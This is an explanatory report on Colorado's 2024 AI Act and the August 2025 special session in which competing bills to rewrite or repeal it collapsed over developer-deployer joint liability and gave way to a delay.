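# Colorado's August 2025 special session and the delay of its AI Act

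## Colorado's AI Act and why the governor called lawmakers back

The Colorado AI Act (Senate Bill 24-205) was a 2024 state law on discrimination by artificial intelligence systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. No other American state had regulated such systems across so many sectors. Its main duties were due to start on February 1, 2026. In August 2025 Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, called the state legislature, the General Assembly, into special session. Special sessions are short meetings outside the usual January-to-May calendar, and the governor sets their agenda. Lawmakers could not agree on how to rewrite the Act and instead delayed its start to June 30, 2026. In May 2026, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), Polis signed a law to replace it.

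### What the Act required

The Act divided its duties between developers and deployers of AI systems. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a developer was anyone doing business in Colorado who developed an AI system or intentionally and substantially modified one. A deployer was anyone doing business there who used a high-risk system, meaning one that made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision had "a material legal or similarly significant effect" on a Colorado resident's access to, or the cost or terms of, education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

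If an employer with 200 staff bought a tool from a software vendor to score job applications, the vendor would be the developer and the employer would be the deployer. The law would still apply if a recruiter looked at the scores and then chose whom to interview, because "substantial factor" covered any AI-generated recommendation that served as a basis for the decision. Industry groups spent much of the next year trying to narrow that phrase.

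The vendor and the employer each had to use reasonable care to protect applicants from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The Act defined this as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of their age, disability, race, sex or another protected characteristic. Because the definition includes impact, a tool that marks down applicants for gaps in their work history, and so rejects more women than men, could meet it even if nobody intended that result. The Colorado Sun (2024) noted when the bill was signed that the law regulated AI systems regardless of intent.

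Because "reasonable care" is a vague standard, the Act gave companies a way to meet it. A company that met the Act's listed requirements and followed any rules the attorney general added would have a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. In an enforcement case, the attorney general would then have to show otherwise.

For the vendor the list was mostly documentation. It had to give the employer:

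- a description of the tool's foreseeable uses and its known harmful ones
- summaries of the training data
- the known limits of the tool and its risks of discrimination
- an account of how the vendor had tested it, and of how people should use and monitor it

The vendor also had to post a summary of its high-risk systems on its website. If its own testing or a credible report from a customer showed that the tool had caused discrimination, the vendor had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of. The vendor could withhold trade secrets.

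The Act required more of the employer, which needed a risk management program that was reasonable given its size and a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The employer also had to complete an impact assessment describing the tool's purpose, data and risks of discrimination, and the steps taken to address those risks. It had to repeat the assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. A separate yearly review had to check that the tool was not discriminating. If the employer discovered that it was, the employer had to notify the attorney general within 90 days.

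The applicant would learn before the decision that an AI system was involved and what it was for. A rejected applicant was entitled to the principal reasons, including how much the tool had contributed and what data it had processed. The rejected applicant could also correct wrong personal data and appeal the decision, with human review where technically feasible.

Employers with fewer than 50 staff were only partly exempt, although news reports often described them as exempt. They could skip the risk program, the impact assessment and the website statement only if they did not train the tool on their own data, kept to its intended uses and passed on any suitable assessment from the vendor. Even then, they owed applicants reasonable care, the notices and the appeal.

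Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. It created no private right of action, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it. Applicants could still bring claims under other laws, and the Act's presumption of reasonable care did not protect employers against those claims. The Act set no penalty amount but made a violation an unfair trade practice, which carried a fine of up to $20,000 per violation, The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. A company had a defense if it found and fixed the problem through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework. The Act did not specify how a vendor and an employer should share responsibility for a discriminatory result that both had helped produce.

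### From the signing to the failed delay

The bill was introduced on April 10, 2024 and passed four weeks later, on May 8, by 41 to 22 in the House and 28 to 7 in the Senate, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Polis signed it on May 17 "with reservations". In his letter to lawmakers, quoted in Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*, he objected to its "complex compliance regime". He signed anyway because he considered the guardrails, limitations and "long timeline for implementation" adequate, according to Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024). Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that he wanted industry and others to use the twenty months before the law was due to take effect to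 "fine tune the provisions".

Within a month, on June 13, 2024, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, the Act's chief sponsor, joined Polis in publishing a letter that conceded the law needed "improvements". They proposed to narrow its definition of AI to the most high-risk systems and to put the burden on developers rather than on small companies that only used AI inside purchased software. They also wanted to replace proactive disclosure with after-the-fact investigation by the attorney general, which would have removed much of what the Act's supporters valued. The Colorado Sun (2024) noted that lawmakers could not change the law before January 2025 without a special session, which it called "highly unlikely".

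A 26-member task force, including legislators, trade associations, companies, academics, unions and consumer advocates, took on the detailed work and met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) groups the proposed changes by how close the members were to agreement. The changes with apparent consensus were "relatively minor", and the report gives no examples. The members made no substantive recommendation on the issues under "firm disagreement", which included the meaning of "substantial factor", the duty of care, the small-business exemption, the right to appeal, trade secrets, any grace period for fixing violations, and possible changes to the start date.

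Rodriguez introduced a bill anyway, SB 25-318, on April 28, 2025, nine days before the regular session ended. It would have delayed much of the law until 2027, or 2029 for certain small businesses, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *What's Next After Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law*. It would also have narrowed the right to appeal and ended the duty to report algorithmic risks proactively, according to The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations*.

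None of this satisfied the companies. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25-318* (2025) lists nine witnesses at the May 5 committee hearing: five opposed the bill, three asked for amendments, one was neutral, and none supported it. TechNet, an industry group, wanted to limit "substantial factor" to cases such as decisions that no human reviews. The Colorado Bankers Association feared that banks would have to notify a customer each time they blocked a card payment as suspected fraud. The neutral witness, Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's labor federation, was frustrated with the industry. "We gave industry 90% of what they wanted," she told the committee, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). She thought the industry could not agree with itself about the rest.

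Forseth had a point about the industry's divisions, and David Stauss, a privacy lawyer, largely agreed. In *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session* (Andrews, 2025), he put the failure down partly to a dispute between developers and deployers over which of them should answer for a model's use after its release. The 2024 Act had not settled that question, and neither did a bill that only reduced the paperwork.

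Rodriguez came to the hearing prepared to reduce his bill to a delay until April 2026, but after the testimony he asked the committee to kill it. The committee first rejected a Republican amendment to delay the act until January 2027, then voted 5 to 2 to kill the bill. That afternoon Polis, Weiser, the mayor of Denver and three of the state's Democrats in Congress sent lawmakers a letter, which Rodriguez did not sign, asking for the same January 2027 date.

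House Democrats made the last attempt the next night, when they tried to attach the delay to SB 322, an unrelated bill about the attorney general's office that had to pass by midnight to leave time for the remaining votes. Government Technology's *Colorado House Fails in Late-Night Move to Slow AI Rules* (2025) attributes the amendment to Representative William Lindstedt, while Colorado Politics (2025) attributes it to Representative Shannon Bird, the bill's House sponsor. Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the 2024 Act in the House, talked until the deadline passed, so both SB 322 and the delay failed.

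### The executive order of August 6

The Act was now set to start on February 1, 2026, only eighteen days after the next regular session would open. On May 19 the Consumer Technology Association, a national trade group, asked Polis for a special session to postpone the law to 2027. It also welcomed his public support for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws (CTA, 2025).

Polis called the special session to deal with a budget shortfall. The Colorado Senate's *Senate Journal* (2025) prints his Executive Order D 2025 009 in full. President Trump had signed H.R. 1, a federal tax and spending law, on July 4. Colorado bases its taxes on federal taxable income and adopts federal changes automatically, so new federal deductions, most of them for corporations, cut the state's revenue for a year it had already budgeted. The governor's budget office projected a deficit of $783 million. Polis ordered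 a hiring freeze and summoned lawmakers for August 21.

The order contains eleven agenda items. Seven concern taxes and the budget, two concern health care and one concerns food assistance. The last, on AI, covers "adjustments and reductions to the fiscal and implementation impacts of SB24-205" on businesses and on state and local governments. The state constitution limited the session to the listed subjects, but the AI item was broad enough to allow anything from a new effective date to a new law.

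Polis justified the item as a way to save money. State agencies also use AI in consequential decisions, and he put their cost of complying at "near $5 million annually", which would require extra appropriations in the current fiscal year because the Act was due to take effect in February. That is about 0.6 percent of the gap he was asking lawmakers to close. He said the Act also imposed high costs on local governments and businesses, but gave no figure for either. If the aim was to relieve that year's budget, delaying the start date to the end of the fiscal year, June 30, or later would have provided most of that relief without changing the Act's substance.

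Polis also asked lawmakers to "streamline the requirements" so that the law still protected consumers and prevented discrimination "while being simpler and less expensive to implement", and to "consider" allowing more time. Timing explains these requests better than the budget does. Polis cited the "short timeline" between January and February and reminded lawmakers that the changes promised in the joint letter "haven't happened yet". The budget is a weak explanation because he had been making versions of these requests since 2024, and the trade association's plea for a special session came six weeks before Trump signed H.R. 1.

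### Who wanted what

Weiser would have to write the rules and enforce them. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318 (May 5, 2025)*, Weiser (2025) called the Act "a problematic law" and the bill to amend it inadequate. He recommended a one-year delay if lawmakers could not address his concerns in time. In August, his office declined to comment on the legislation.

Rodriguez agreed that the Act needed changes, but he told The Colorado Sun, "We shouldn't be focusing on this in special session." He had planned to negotiate over the summer and introduce a bill in January. He also doubted that lawmakers could pass one in three days, the session's likely length.

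Business groups mainly wanted a delay and were much less sure what to do with the extra time. Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and a member of the task force, told Andrews that the chamber supported a delay but would take no position on any bill until it knew which ones might get a vote. Asked what a "friendly" bill would look like, she replied, "You would have to ask our different members." TechFreedom's *Please Pause and Improve Colorado’s AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025), a letter dated the day the session opened, likewise asked for a pause followed by "targeted improvements."

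Consumer and labor groups opposed delay itself. In a joint brief to legislators, which Andrews quotes, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Consumer Reports, the Colorado AFL-CIO and Towards Justice accused "Big Tech and venture capital groups" of having "moved the goalposts during negotiations" while lobbying Congress to block state AI laws altogether. "Delaying implementation would reward these tactics," they wrote. They were chiefly defending people in the position of the applicant in the example above. Consumer Reports' *CR joins allies in explaining what to know about Colorado’s AI law* argues that people often do not know that an algorithm has rejected them, and so cannot challenge a decision based on wrong or biased information.

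These groups were more willing to compromise than the brief suggests. Stauss expected them to give up the right to appeal, accept a weaker duty of care and drop the requirement to report discrimination to the attorney general. Two days before the session, Bloomberg Law's *Businesses Face Softer AI Rules in Potential Colorado Compromise* (2025) reported that Rodriguez and Titone would propose to stop requiring developers to proactively assess their systems for discrimination. Their bill would be one of four rival bills. Pluribus News' *Consumer, labor groups back plan to replace Colorado AI law* reported that a broad coalition of consumer, labor and civil rights groups supported the plan, even though it would dramatically scale back the 2024 Act.

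## The four bills introduced to rewrite, narrow or repeal the law

Lawmakers introduced four bills on the AI Act as the session opened on August 21. *Lawmakers to Decide the Future of Colorado's AI Law* (2025), a MultiState newsletter on state AI bills, gave only two of them much chance of passing. One was Senate Bill 25B-004 (SB 4), from the sponsors of the 2024 Act. The other, House Bill 25B-1008 (HB 1008), had bipartisan sponsors and the support of technology companies. The remaining two, HB 25B-1009 and SB 25B-008, had only Republican sponsors, and Democrats controlled both chambers.

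Suppose a woman who spent three years at home with her children applies for a job at the 200-person employer from the earlier example. The software vendor's tool marks her down for the gap in her work history, and she is rejected. The bills differed in what she would learn about the tool, who could act on her behalf, and whether the vendor would be held responsible for the result.

### SB 4 and the twenty characteristics

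Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced SB 4, with Representatives Brianna Titone and Jennifer Bacon as its House sponsors. The bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Measures Effective No Later Than June 30, 2026, to Increase Transparency*, would have replaced the entire 2024 law with a "Colorado Artificial Intelligence Sunshine Act." It would have removed companies' general duty of reasonable care against discrimination, employers' risk programs and impact assessments, reports to the attorney general, and applicants' right to appeal. Most of the remaining requirements concerned disclosure and would have started on February 1, 2026; the June 30 date in the title was only an outer limit.

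The vendor had to give the employer an analysis of whether the tool's intended uses, foreseeable uses or foreseeable misuses risked breaking Colorado's consumer protection or anti-discrimination laws. It also had to describe what it had done about those risks and supply any other information the employer needed to comply.

The employer had to notify the woman before it used the tool on her application. The notice had to be in plain language, name the vendor, product and version number, and explain at what stage of hiring the tool was used. Within 30 days of using the tool, the employer had to give her a second document listing the types and sources of the personal characteristics that the tool had collected, analyzed or inferred, and the twenty characteristics that had most influenced the output, or all of them if there were fewer than twenty. "Personal characteristics" included health, location,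 economic situation and inferences about a group she belonged to. She could ask to see the data and correct anything inaccurate.

The list would probably have shown that the tool considered her employment gap. It might not have shown that the gap hurt her chances, because the bill did not require the employer to say how much each characteristic counted or whether it counted for or against her. She would have learned more about the tool's inputs than under the 2024 Act, but less about why she was rejected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, described the bill as preserving a right to an explanation of "how and why" a decision was made, which goes further than the introduced text did. She would have had nothing to correct if her work history was accurate, and the bill would have removed her right to appeal.

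SB 4 required less of each company than the 2024 Act, but it applied to more companies and more software. It defined an "algorithmic decision system" as any computational process that used statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that helped a person decide something. The bill excluded spreadsheets, calculators, spam filters and other routine tools. It replaced the disputed phrase "substantial factor" with a wider test, under which the duties applied if the system had merely "informed, or influenced" the decision. A company that only resold someone else's tool counted as a developer. The bill also removed the partial exemption for employers with fewer than 50 staff. The 2024 Act required a statement of reasons only for people who received an adverse decision, while SB 4 required companies to give its list to everyone the tool had assessed, including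 successful job applicants.

This breadth made the bill expensive for the state, which also uses such systems. The official cost estimate, the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025), was at least $4.4 million in the current budget year and $7.1 million in the next, counting only the governor's technology office and the courts. The analysts expected the bill to affect 71,000 people a year in the probation service, which uses software to assign risk scores. They assumed that a tenth of those people would challenge the findings and that each case would take about 90 minutes.

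The estimate does not show whether SB 4 would have cost the state more than the 2024 Act, because the analysts measured SB 4 against the existing budget, which funded only half a position for the 2024 Act. Governor Jared Polis had put the state's costs under that Act at nearly $5 million a year. Still, Polis had called lawmakers back to close a deficit, and SB 4 needed new money immediately.

The sponsors presented SB 4 as a simplification that kept the most important protections. Rodriguez called it "a culmination of the feedback from two years of working on policy", according to the ACLU of Colorado, which publicized the bill's launch. David Seligman, who directs the legal nonprofit Towards Justice, said that people facing decisions about jobs, apartments or medical care have "a right to know what sort of factors those decisions are relying upon." The 2024 Act had put most of the work on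 employers and other deployers, although developers knew more about how their systems behaved. The backers argued that if developers shared the liability, they would help their customers find and remove bias before anyone sued.

Many consumer and labor groups came to the first hearing on SB25B-004. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25B-004* (2025) lists 45 witnesses, of whom 26 supported the bill, 14 wanted amendments, three opposed it and two were neutral. Rodriguez's previous bill had drawn no supporters in May. Those asking for amendments included TechNet, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and the governor's technology and economic development offices. The Senate Business, Labor and Technology Committee passed the bill 4 to 3.

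### Who pays under joint and several liability

SB 4 also made the developer and the deployer of a system "jointly and severally liable" for any violation of law that the deployer's use of the system facilitated. Either could have to pay all the damages, whatever its share of the fault. The rewrite later failed because of this provision.

Suppose the woman wins a discrimination case, and the court sets her damages at $100,000 and finds the employer 80 percent at fault and the vendor 20 percent. Colorado's usual rule (C.R.S. Section 13-21-111.5) limits each defendant's liability to its own share of the fault, except where defendants consciously conspired. The employer would owe $80,000 and the vendor $20,000. If the employer had gone bankrupt, the woman would collect only the vendor's $20,000.

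Under SB 4 she could demand the full $100,000 from either company, though she could not collect more than $100,000 in total. A vendor that paid everything could then try to recover the employer's share, because Colorado divides the cost between joint wrongdoers by their relative fault, under the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Pro rata shares* (2026). What the vendor finally paid would therefore depend on how much the employer could afford:

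| The employer can pay | Usual rule: the woman collects | Usual rule: the vendor pays | SB 4: the woman collects | SB 4: the vendor finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 or more | $100,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| $30,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| Nothing | $20,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Joint liability moves the risk of an insolvent employer from the injured person to the vendor. Likewise, an employer would have to cover for a vendor that had gone out of business. Even when both companies are solvent, one may have to pay first and then spend time and legal fees recovering the other's share. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *ACTION ALERT* (2025) correctly warned members that a business only 5 percent at fault could have to pay all of the damages, but it did not mention that the business could then claim the other 95 percent from the other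 party.

The usual rule is less settled than this example suggests. Colorado's courts have generally read it broadly. The Colorado Supreme Court has applied it to intentional as well as negligent acts, and in *Blakeland v Taghavi* (2023) the Colorado Court of Appeals applied it even to damage that the trial court could not divide between the defendants. But the rule covers "negligence or fault", and a company can violate a statute without either. According to *Non-Party Liability*, a legal reference chapter, it is undecided whether the rule applies to violations of laws such as the Consumer Protection Act, and two trial courts refused to instruct juries that it did. In some cases, a vendor therefore could not be sure the $20,000 limit would apply, even without SB 4.

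SB 4's clause also applied beyond hiring and lending. It covered a "violation of law", meaning any law, and the text did not limit it to the eight fields, such as employment and housing, in which companies owed disclosures. The text also did not require the developer to be at fault. SB 4 created no private right of action, so the woman could not have sued over a missing notice. The attorney general and, according to the Legislative Council's analysts, district attorneys would have enforced the notices. But she could already bring a discrimination claim against the employer under other laws, and SB 4 would have made the vendor liable for that claim too. The new liability would have taken effect as soon as the governor signed the bill, possibly months before the first disclosures were due.

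### The misuse defense

A developer could escape joint liability by proving that the deployer had misused the system. It had to show:

1. that the violation resulted from the deployer's misuse
2. that the developer had taken "all reasonable steps available, contractual or otherwise", to prevent that misuse
3. either that it had neither intended the misuse nor been able reasonably to foresee it, or that it had specifically disallowed the misuse in its disclosures to the deployer

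MultiState's summary joins the two halves of the third condition with "and", but the bill uses "or". The difference matters considerably to vendors because many misuses are foreseeable, and SB 4 required developers to describe those in writing. Under the bill's wording, a developer that could foresee a misuse could still use the defense if it had prohibited the misuse in its disclosures and done what it reasonably could to stop it.

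If the employer had used the applicant-shortlisting tool to choose whom to lay off, the vendor would have had a good defense, provided that its disclosures and contract ruled out that use and it had no other reasonable way to prevent it. In the woman's case, the employer used the tool for the purpose the vendor had sold it for, so the defense would fail at its first condition, that the tool was misused.

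The clause, which news reports often called a safe harbor, did not protect a vendor whose product discriminated in ordinary use, and it left in place any liability the vendor had for its own conduct. The employer had no equivalent defense. It remained jointly liable even for a flaw in the vendor's software that it could not detect, although it could try to recover the vendor's share afterward.

### HB 1008 and reliance on existing law

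Representatives William Lindstedt and Michael Carter and Senators Judy Amabile and Lisa Frizell sponsored HB 1008. All but Frizell were Democrats. Their bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems*, also repealed the 2024 duties but replaced them with much less. Its premise was that Colorado already had laws against discrimination and deceptive business practices and needed only to clarify that they applied to AI.

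The woman in the example would have been told nothing, because a deployer would have had to disclose its system only if the system itself communicated with a person, by text, audio or video, to provide or deny a job, loan, home or other listed service. An employer that used a chatbot to interview candidates would have had to tell them so at the start, and name the developer and the product, unless a reasonable person would find it obvious. It would not have had to disclose a tool that scored applications in the background, because the tool did not interact with anyone. Developers of any conversational AI would have had to disclose that it was not human only if a consumer asked.

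The attorney general alone could enforce the bill's disclosure rules, and could ask a court for an injunction, the return of money made through the violation, and damages payable to the people harmed. The bill also confirmed that designing, developing or using an AI system could create liability under Colorado's anti-discrimination law. According to its official summary, an individual could file a complaint against the developer with the Colorado Civil Rights Division.

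The woman could have complained about the vendor as well as the employer, but only "to the extent that a violation" of the existing law "can be established". The bill did not explain how rules written mainly for employers would apply to a software vendor. It also did not include joint liability, so Colorado's usual rule on damages would still apply. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff, in *HB 25B-1008* (2025), expected few additional complaints. The lack of notice is an obvious reason, though the staff did not cite it, since people seldom complain about a tool they do not know exists.

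The bill gave public bodies better terms than private employers. It required vendors selling AI products or services to a state agency to certify that the products or services complied with the bill, and to cover the agency's costs if they did not. These terms applied even if the parties left them out of the contract, as long as AI was the contract's main purpose. A private employer, such as the 200-person company in the example, would have had to negotiate the same protection itself.

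HB 1008 would have repealed the 2024 Act 90 days after the session, in late November 2025, but its new rules would not have started until January 1, 2027. The 2024 duties would never have begun, and Colorado would have had no AI-specific rules on these decisions for about thirteen months. The bill would also have saved the state about $34,000 in the budget year then under way.

Supporters talked mostly about the burden of the 2024 Act. Jon Nordmark, co-founder of the software company Iterate.ai, said it would make small developers produce large volumes of documentation, according to Colorado Politics' *New AI bill in Colorado would mandate disclosure of ‘non-human’ nature* (2025). The mayors of Denver, Colorado Springs and Aurora, of different political affiliations, wrote jointly that the state "cannot afford" to let the Act take effect in its current form. Frizell argued that businesses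 could actually implement her bill and called SB 4 "a business killer", according to MultiState.

The ACLU of Colorado and AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans, registered as opponents of HB 1008, according to FastDemocracy's *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems* (2025). SB 4's backers had already attacked a rival proposal, apparently this one, as the "Big Tech Immunity Act". The label was inaccurate, because the introduced text exposed developers to discrimination complaints and to lawsuits by the attorney general. The stronger criticism is that the people affected would rarely have known enough to use those remedies. The House Business Affairs and Labor Committee passed an amended version 8 to 5, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2025). Three Democrats, including Lindstedt, joined the committee's five Republicans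 in favor.

### The two Republican bills

Representative Ron Weinberg's HB 1009 was the only one of the four bills that kept the 2024 Act's framework. Its text, published by the Colorado General Assembly as *Concerning Artificial Intelligence Systems*, moved the Act's start date to August 1, 2027 and limited the Act to decisions about employment or "public safety", a new category that it did not define. It removed the Act's other seven fields, such as lending and housing.

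The bill exempted any business with fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in annual revenue. Because either test was enough, a highly profitable software company with 200 employees would have been exempt, as would a larger company with very little revenue. The bill also exempted local governments with fewer than 100,000 residents, which would have left only the eleven largest counties covered, according to The Denver Gazette's *Amend or repeal?*.

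The employer in the example has 200 staff, so it would have owed the woman nothing under this bill. If it had employed 300 people and met the revenue threshold, she would have had all the rights in the 2024 Act, but eighteen months later. The vendor would have kept its duty of care and paperwork requirements only if it was also above both thresholds. As before, only the attorney general could have enforced these requirements.

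Senator Mark Baisley's SB 25B-008 (SB 8), *Concerning Clarifying Anti-Discrimination Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems*, went furthest. It would have repealed the Act on January 1, 2026, a month before the main duties began, and replaced it with one main rule, that Colorado's existing bans on discrimination apply in full whether or not someone uses software to discriminate. Baisley argued in the bill's opening declaration that the law should treat present and future technologies alike and should not make developers answer for discrimination they neither intended nor knowingly helped. He also offered the text to the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that circulates model bills among the states. MultiState noted that he was running for governor and suggested that SB 8 might be more of a "show bill" than a serious attempt to pass a law.

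Under SB 8 the woman would have received no notice. She could still have brought a claim against the employer under existing law, with the same burden of proof as before. The vendor would have been liable under the new provision only if it had intentionally engaged in the discrimination, directed it or knowingly aided it. A vendor that had never checked how its tool treated women with career gaps would probably have met none of those conditions. SB 4, by contrast, would have made the vendor share responsibility unless it could prove misuse. The 2024 Act had left the vendor's responsibility in such a case open.

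Before the session, Colorado Newsline's *At least 4 bills to reform sweeping AI law expected* (2025) reported that neither Republican had found a sponsor in the other chamber. Both bills died on the first day. Weinberg presented HB 1009 and then asked the House committee to postpone it indefinitely, which kills a bill. The committee agreed by 8 votes to 4, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For HB25B-1009* (2025). The Senate's State, Veterans and Military Affairs Committee rejected SB 8 by 3 votes to 2 after about ten minutes, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25B-008* (2025).

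The table compares the four bills as introduced, for a woman whom an employer with 200 staff rejected after using the vendor's tool.

| | SB 4 | HB 1008 | HB 1009 | SB 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2024 duties** | Replaced with disclosure | Repealed | Kept for employment and public safety | Repealed |
| **What she learns** | That the employer uses the tool, and up to twenty characteristics that influenced its output | Nothing, unless the AI communicates with her | Nothing, because the employer is exempt | Nothing |
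| **What the state can enforce** | Disclosure duties of both companies | Consumer protection law against both companies | The vendor's duties, if it is above both size thresholds | Existing discrimination law |
| **Whom she can pursue for discrimination** | The employer, with the vendor jointly liable unless it proves misuse | The employer, and the vendor if it broke existing law | The employer, under existing law | The employer, and the vendor only if it acted with intent or knowledge |
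| **Main start date** | February 1, 2026 (joint liability on signing) | January 1, 2027 | August 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026 |

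## How the Sunday agreement fell apart over liability and became a delay

Lawmakers opened the special session on Thursday, August 21, with 33 bills and had 13 left by the end of the day, according to Colorado Politics' *Special Session Day 1 recap* (2025). Two of those concerned AI. Over the next three days, the sponsors of SB 4 gave up much of its disclosure system to win support, while the competing bill, HB 1008, was reduced to a simple delay of the AI Act. By Sunday night, leading Democrats thought they had the framework of an agreement, but it began to fail on Monday morning.

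### What SB 4's sponsors conceded by Sunday

The first concessions came in committee on Thursday. As introduced, SB 4 covered almost any software that produced a score or recommendation to help someone make a decision. The *Senate Journal* shows that the Business, Labor and Technology Committee narrowed this to technology that processed personal characteristics and was a "contributing factor" in one of the eight kinds of decision the bill listed, such as hiring or lending. This test was probably still easier to meet than the 2024 Act's "substantial factor" test, and the bill would still have covered the tool that scored job applications in the earlier example.

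The committee also exempted open-source developers, meaning those who let anyone freely use, study, modify and share every component they had built. This exemption applied to the whole law, so it would have freed them from joint liability as well as paperwork. Banks would not have had to send notices about individual card payments or anti-fraud tools, which addressed the complaint the Colorado Bankers Association had made in May. Public bodies could have skipped some disclosures if the same information was available through a public records request and they told people how to make one.

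On Sunday, August 24, the Senate Appropriations Committee moved the start of the disclosure duties from February 1 to May 1, 2026. It also exempted the probation service's risk-scoring software, which the state's analysts had expected to produce thousands of challenges a year. The same amendment added $2,695,533 in new spending for the budget year then under way. About $1.77 million, enough for eight full-time positions, would have gone to the governor's technology office, and the rest to the courts and the labor and personnel departments. Later that day, Senator Robert Rodriguez, the bill's chief sponsor, cut the total to about $2.3 million by removing the courts' $406,090, presumably because of the probation exemption.

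Rodriguez also dropped the list of twenty characteristics. The version printed after Sunday's vote, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), would have required employers only to tell applicants how to ask for information. An applicant who asked within 90 days would have received "a description and list of the sources of the personal characteristics" that had most influenced the tool's output. The wording leaves it unclear whether the employer had to describe the characteristics or only where they came from. The woman the employer rejected after a career break would have kept a separate right to see her data and correct mistakes, but she would have had to ask.

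The amendments were not fully consistent. The exemption for public bodies still cited two paragraphs that Rodriguez had just deleted. Read literally, it would have excused a state agency from the correction procedure but not from the new duty to answer requests.

None of these changes delayed joint liability, which would still have begun when the governor signed the bill. But part of the misuse defense depended on disclosures that were now not due until May.

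### The amendment that the Senate adopted and then reversed

Press accounts differ from the legislative record on what happened to the liability clause. According to TSS Colorado's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*, Rodriguez introduced an amendment late on Sunday that would have created joint and several liability and removed the misuse defense, the bill's safe harbor. But the bill had included both joint liability and the defense since Thursday, and both were still in the version printed after Sunday's vote.

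The *Senate Journal* explains the difference. On Sunday Rodriguez offered amendment L.023, which replaced the original joint liability clause and the misuse defense with a new test. Senators adopted it while sitting as the Committee of the Whole, the stage at which the full chamber takes its preliminary vote on a bill. Before they finished that evening, Rodriguez moved to change the record to show that L.023 had not passed, and they agreed by 35 votes to 0. FastDemocracy's history of the bill records this as a "Change from Passed to Lost", but its list of amendments still marks L.023 as passed. TSS Colorado was therefore right that an amendment would have removed the safe harbor, but wrong that it would have introduced joint liability.

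Under L.023, a developer would have shared liability for a deployer's violation only if:

1. the deployer had used the system for its intended or advertised purpose
2. the deployer had used it in a way the developer intended or could reasonably anticipate
3. data reflecting the deployer's own judgment had not materially altered the output

The table shows how both versions would apply to the vendor and employer from the earlier example, assuming the vendor took all reasonable steps to prevent any use it had forbidden.

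| How the employer used the hiring tool | Vendor jointly liable under the original clause? | Vendor jointly liable under L.023? |
|---|---|---|
| To score applicants, as the vendor intended | Yes | Yes |
| To choose whom to lay off, which the vendor had forbidden | No | No |
| To reject applicants with no human review, which the vendor had forbidden but expected | No | Yes |
| To score applicants with its managers' own ratings added, which changed the scores | Yes | No |

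L.023 would have helped vendors whose customers fed their own judgments into the software. It would have hurt vendors that relied on written prohibitions, because forbidding a use would no longer have protected a vendor that could foresee it. It would probably also have shifted the burden of proof from the developer to the person suing. The original clause required the developer to prove misuse, while L.023 instead set conditions for liability, which the person suing normally has to prove. The amendment also confirmed each company's right to recover the other's share and required the jury or judge to set each company's percentage of fault.

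The journal records no reason for the reversal. L.023 may have been a draft of the compromise then under negotiation. According to a Colorado Newsline report republished by the Alamosa Citizen, that compromise would have simplified the disclosures further, let people correct their data and changed how developers and deployers shared liability. No amendment containing that whole package reached the floor, so lobbyists may have been objecting on Monday to a draft that senators never formally considered. But the loss of the misuse defense cannot fully explain the collapse, because the bill awaiting a final vote on Monday still included that defense.

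### Who rejected the agreement, and why

Accounts differ on how much of an agreement existed. Rodriguez said that negotiators had "reached a deal" but also, according to Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law*, that they had the "outlines of a deal". *Colorado Special Session Adjourns After Six Days*, from the credit union trade group GoWest Association, mentions a "stalemate" but no weekend deal. "Outlines of a deal" is probably the most accurate description.

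It is also unclear who had accepted the compromise. Rodriguez named consumer advocates, educators, labor and business, though the Colorado Chamber of Commerce urged lawmakers to vote against the liability provision. The Colorado Sun reported that "some in the tech industry" had joined them but did not identify any company. Rodriguez complained that "overnight, the tech industry decided" against the compromise, but he described it as one that other groups had made. His complaint therefore does not establish that any particular company broke a promise.

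Rodriguez told the Senate, "Big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability." He asked whether a company whose system determines who gets hired or receives medical care should "ever be held to account". Representative Brianna Titone, his co-sponsor, said the companies had called liability a "non-starter" and "didn't want to be responsible for the products that they make".

Titone's account claims more than the public evidence supports. The industry had backed HB 1008, which would have left developers open to discrimination complaints about their own conduct. In their public statements, the business groups opposed a rule that could make a developer pay for its customer's share of the fault, but they did not propose another way to compensate someone whose employer could not pay.

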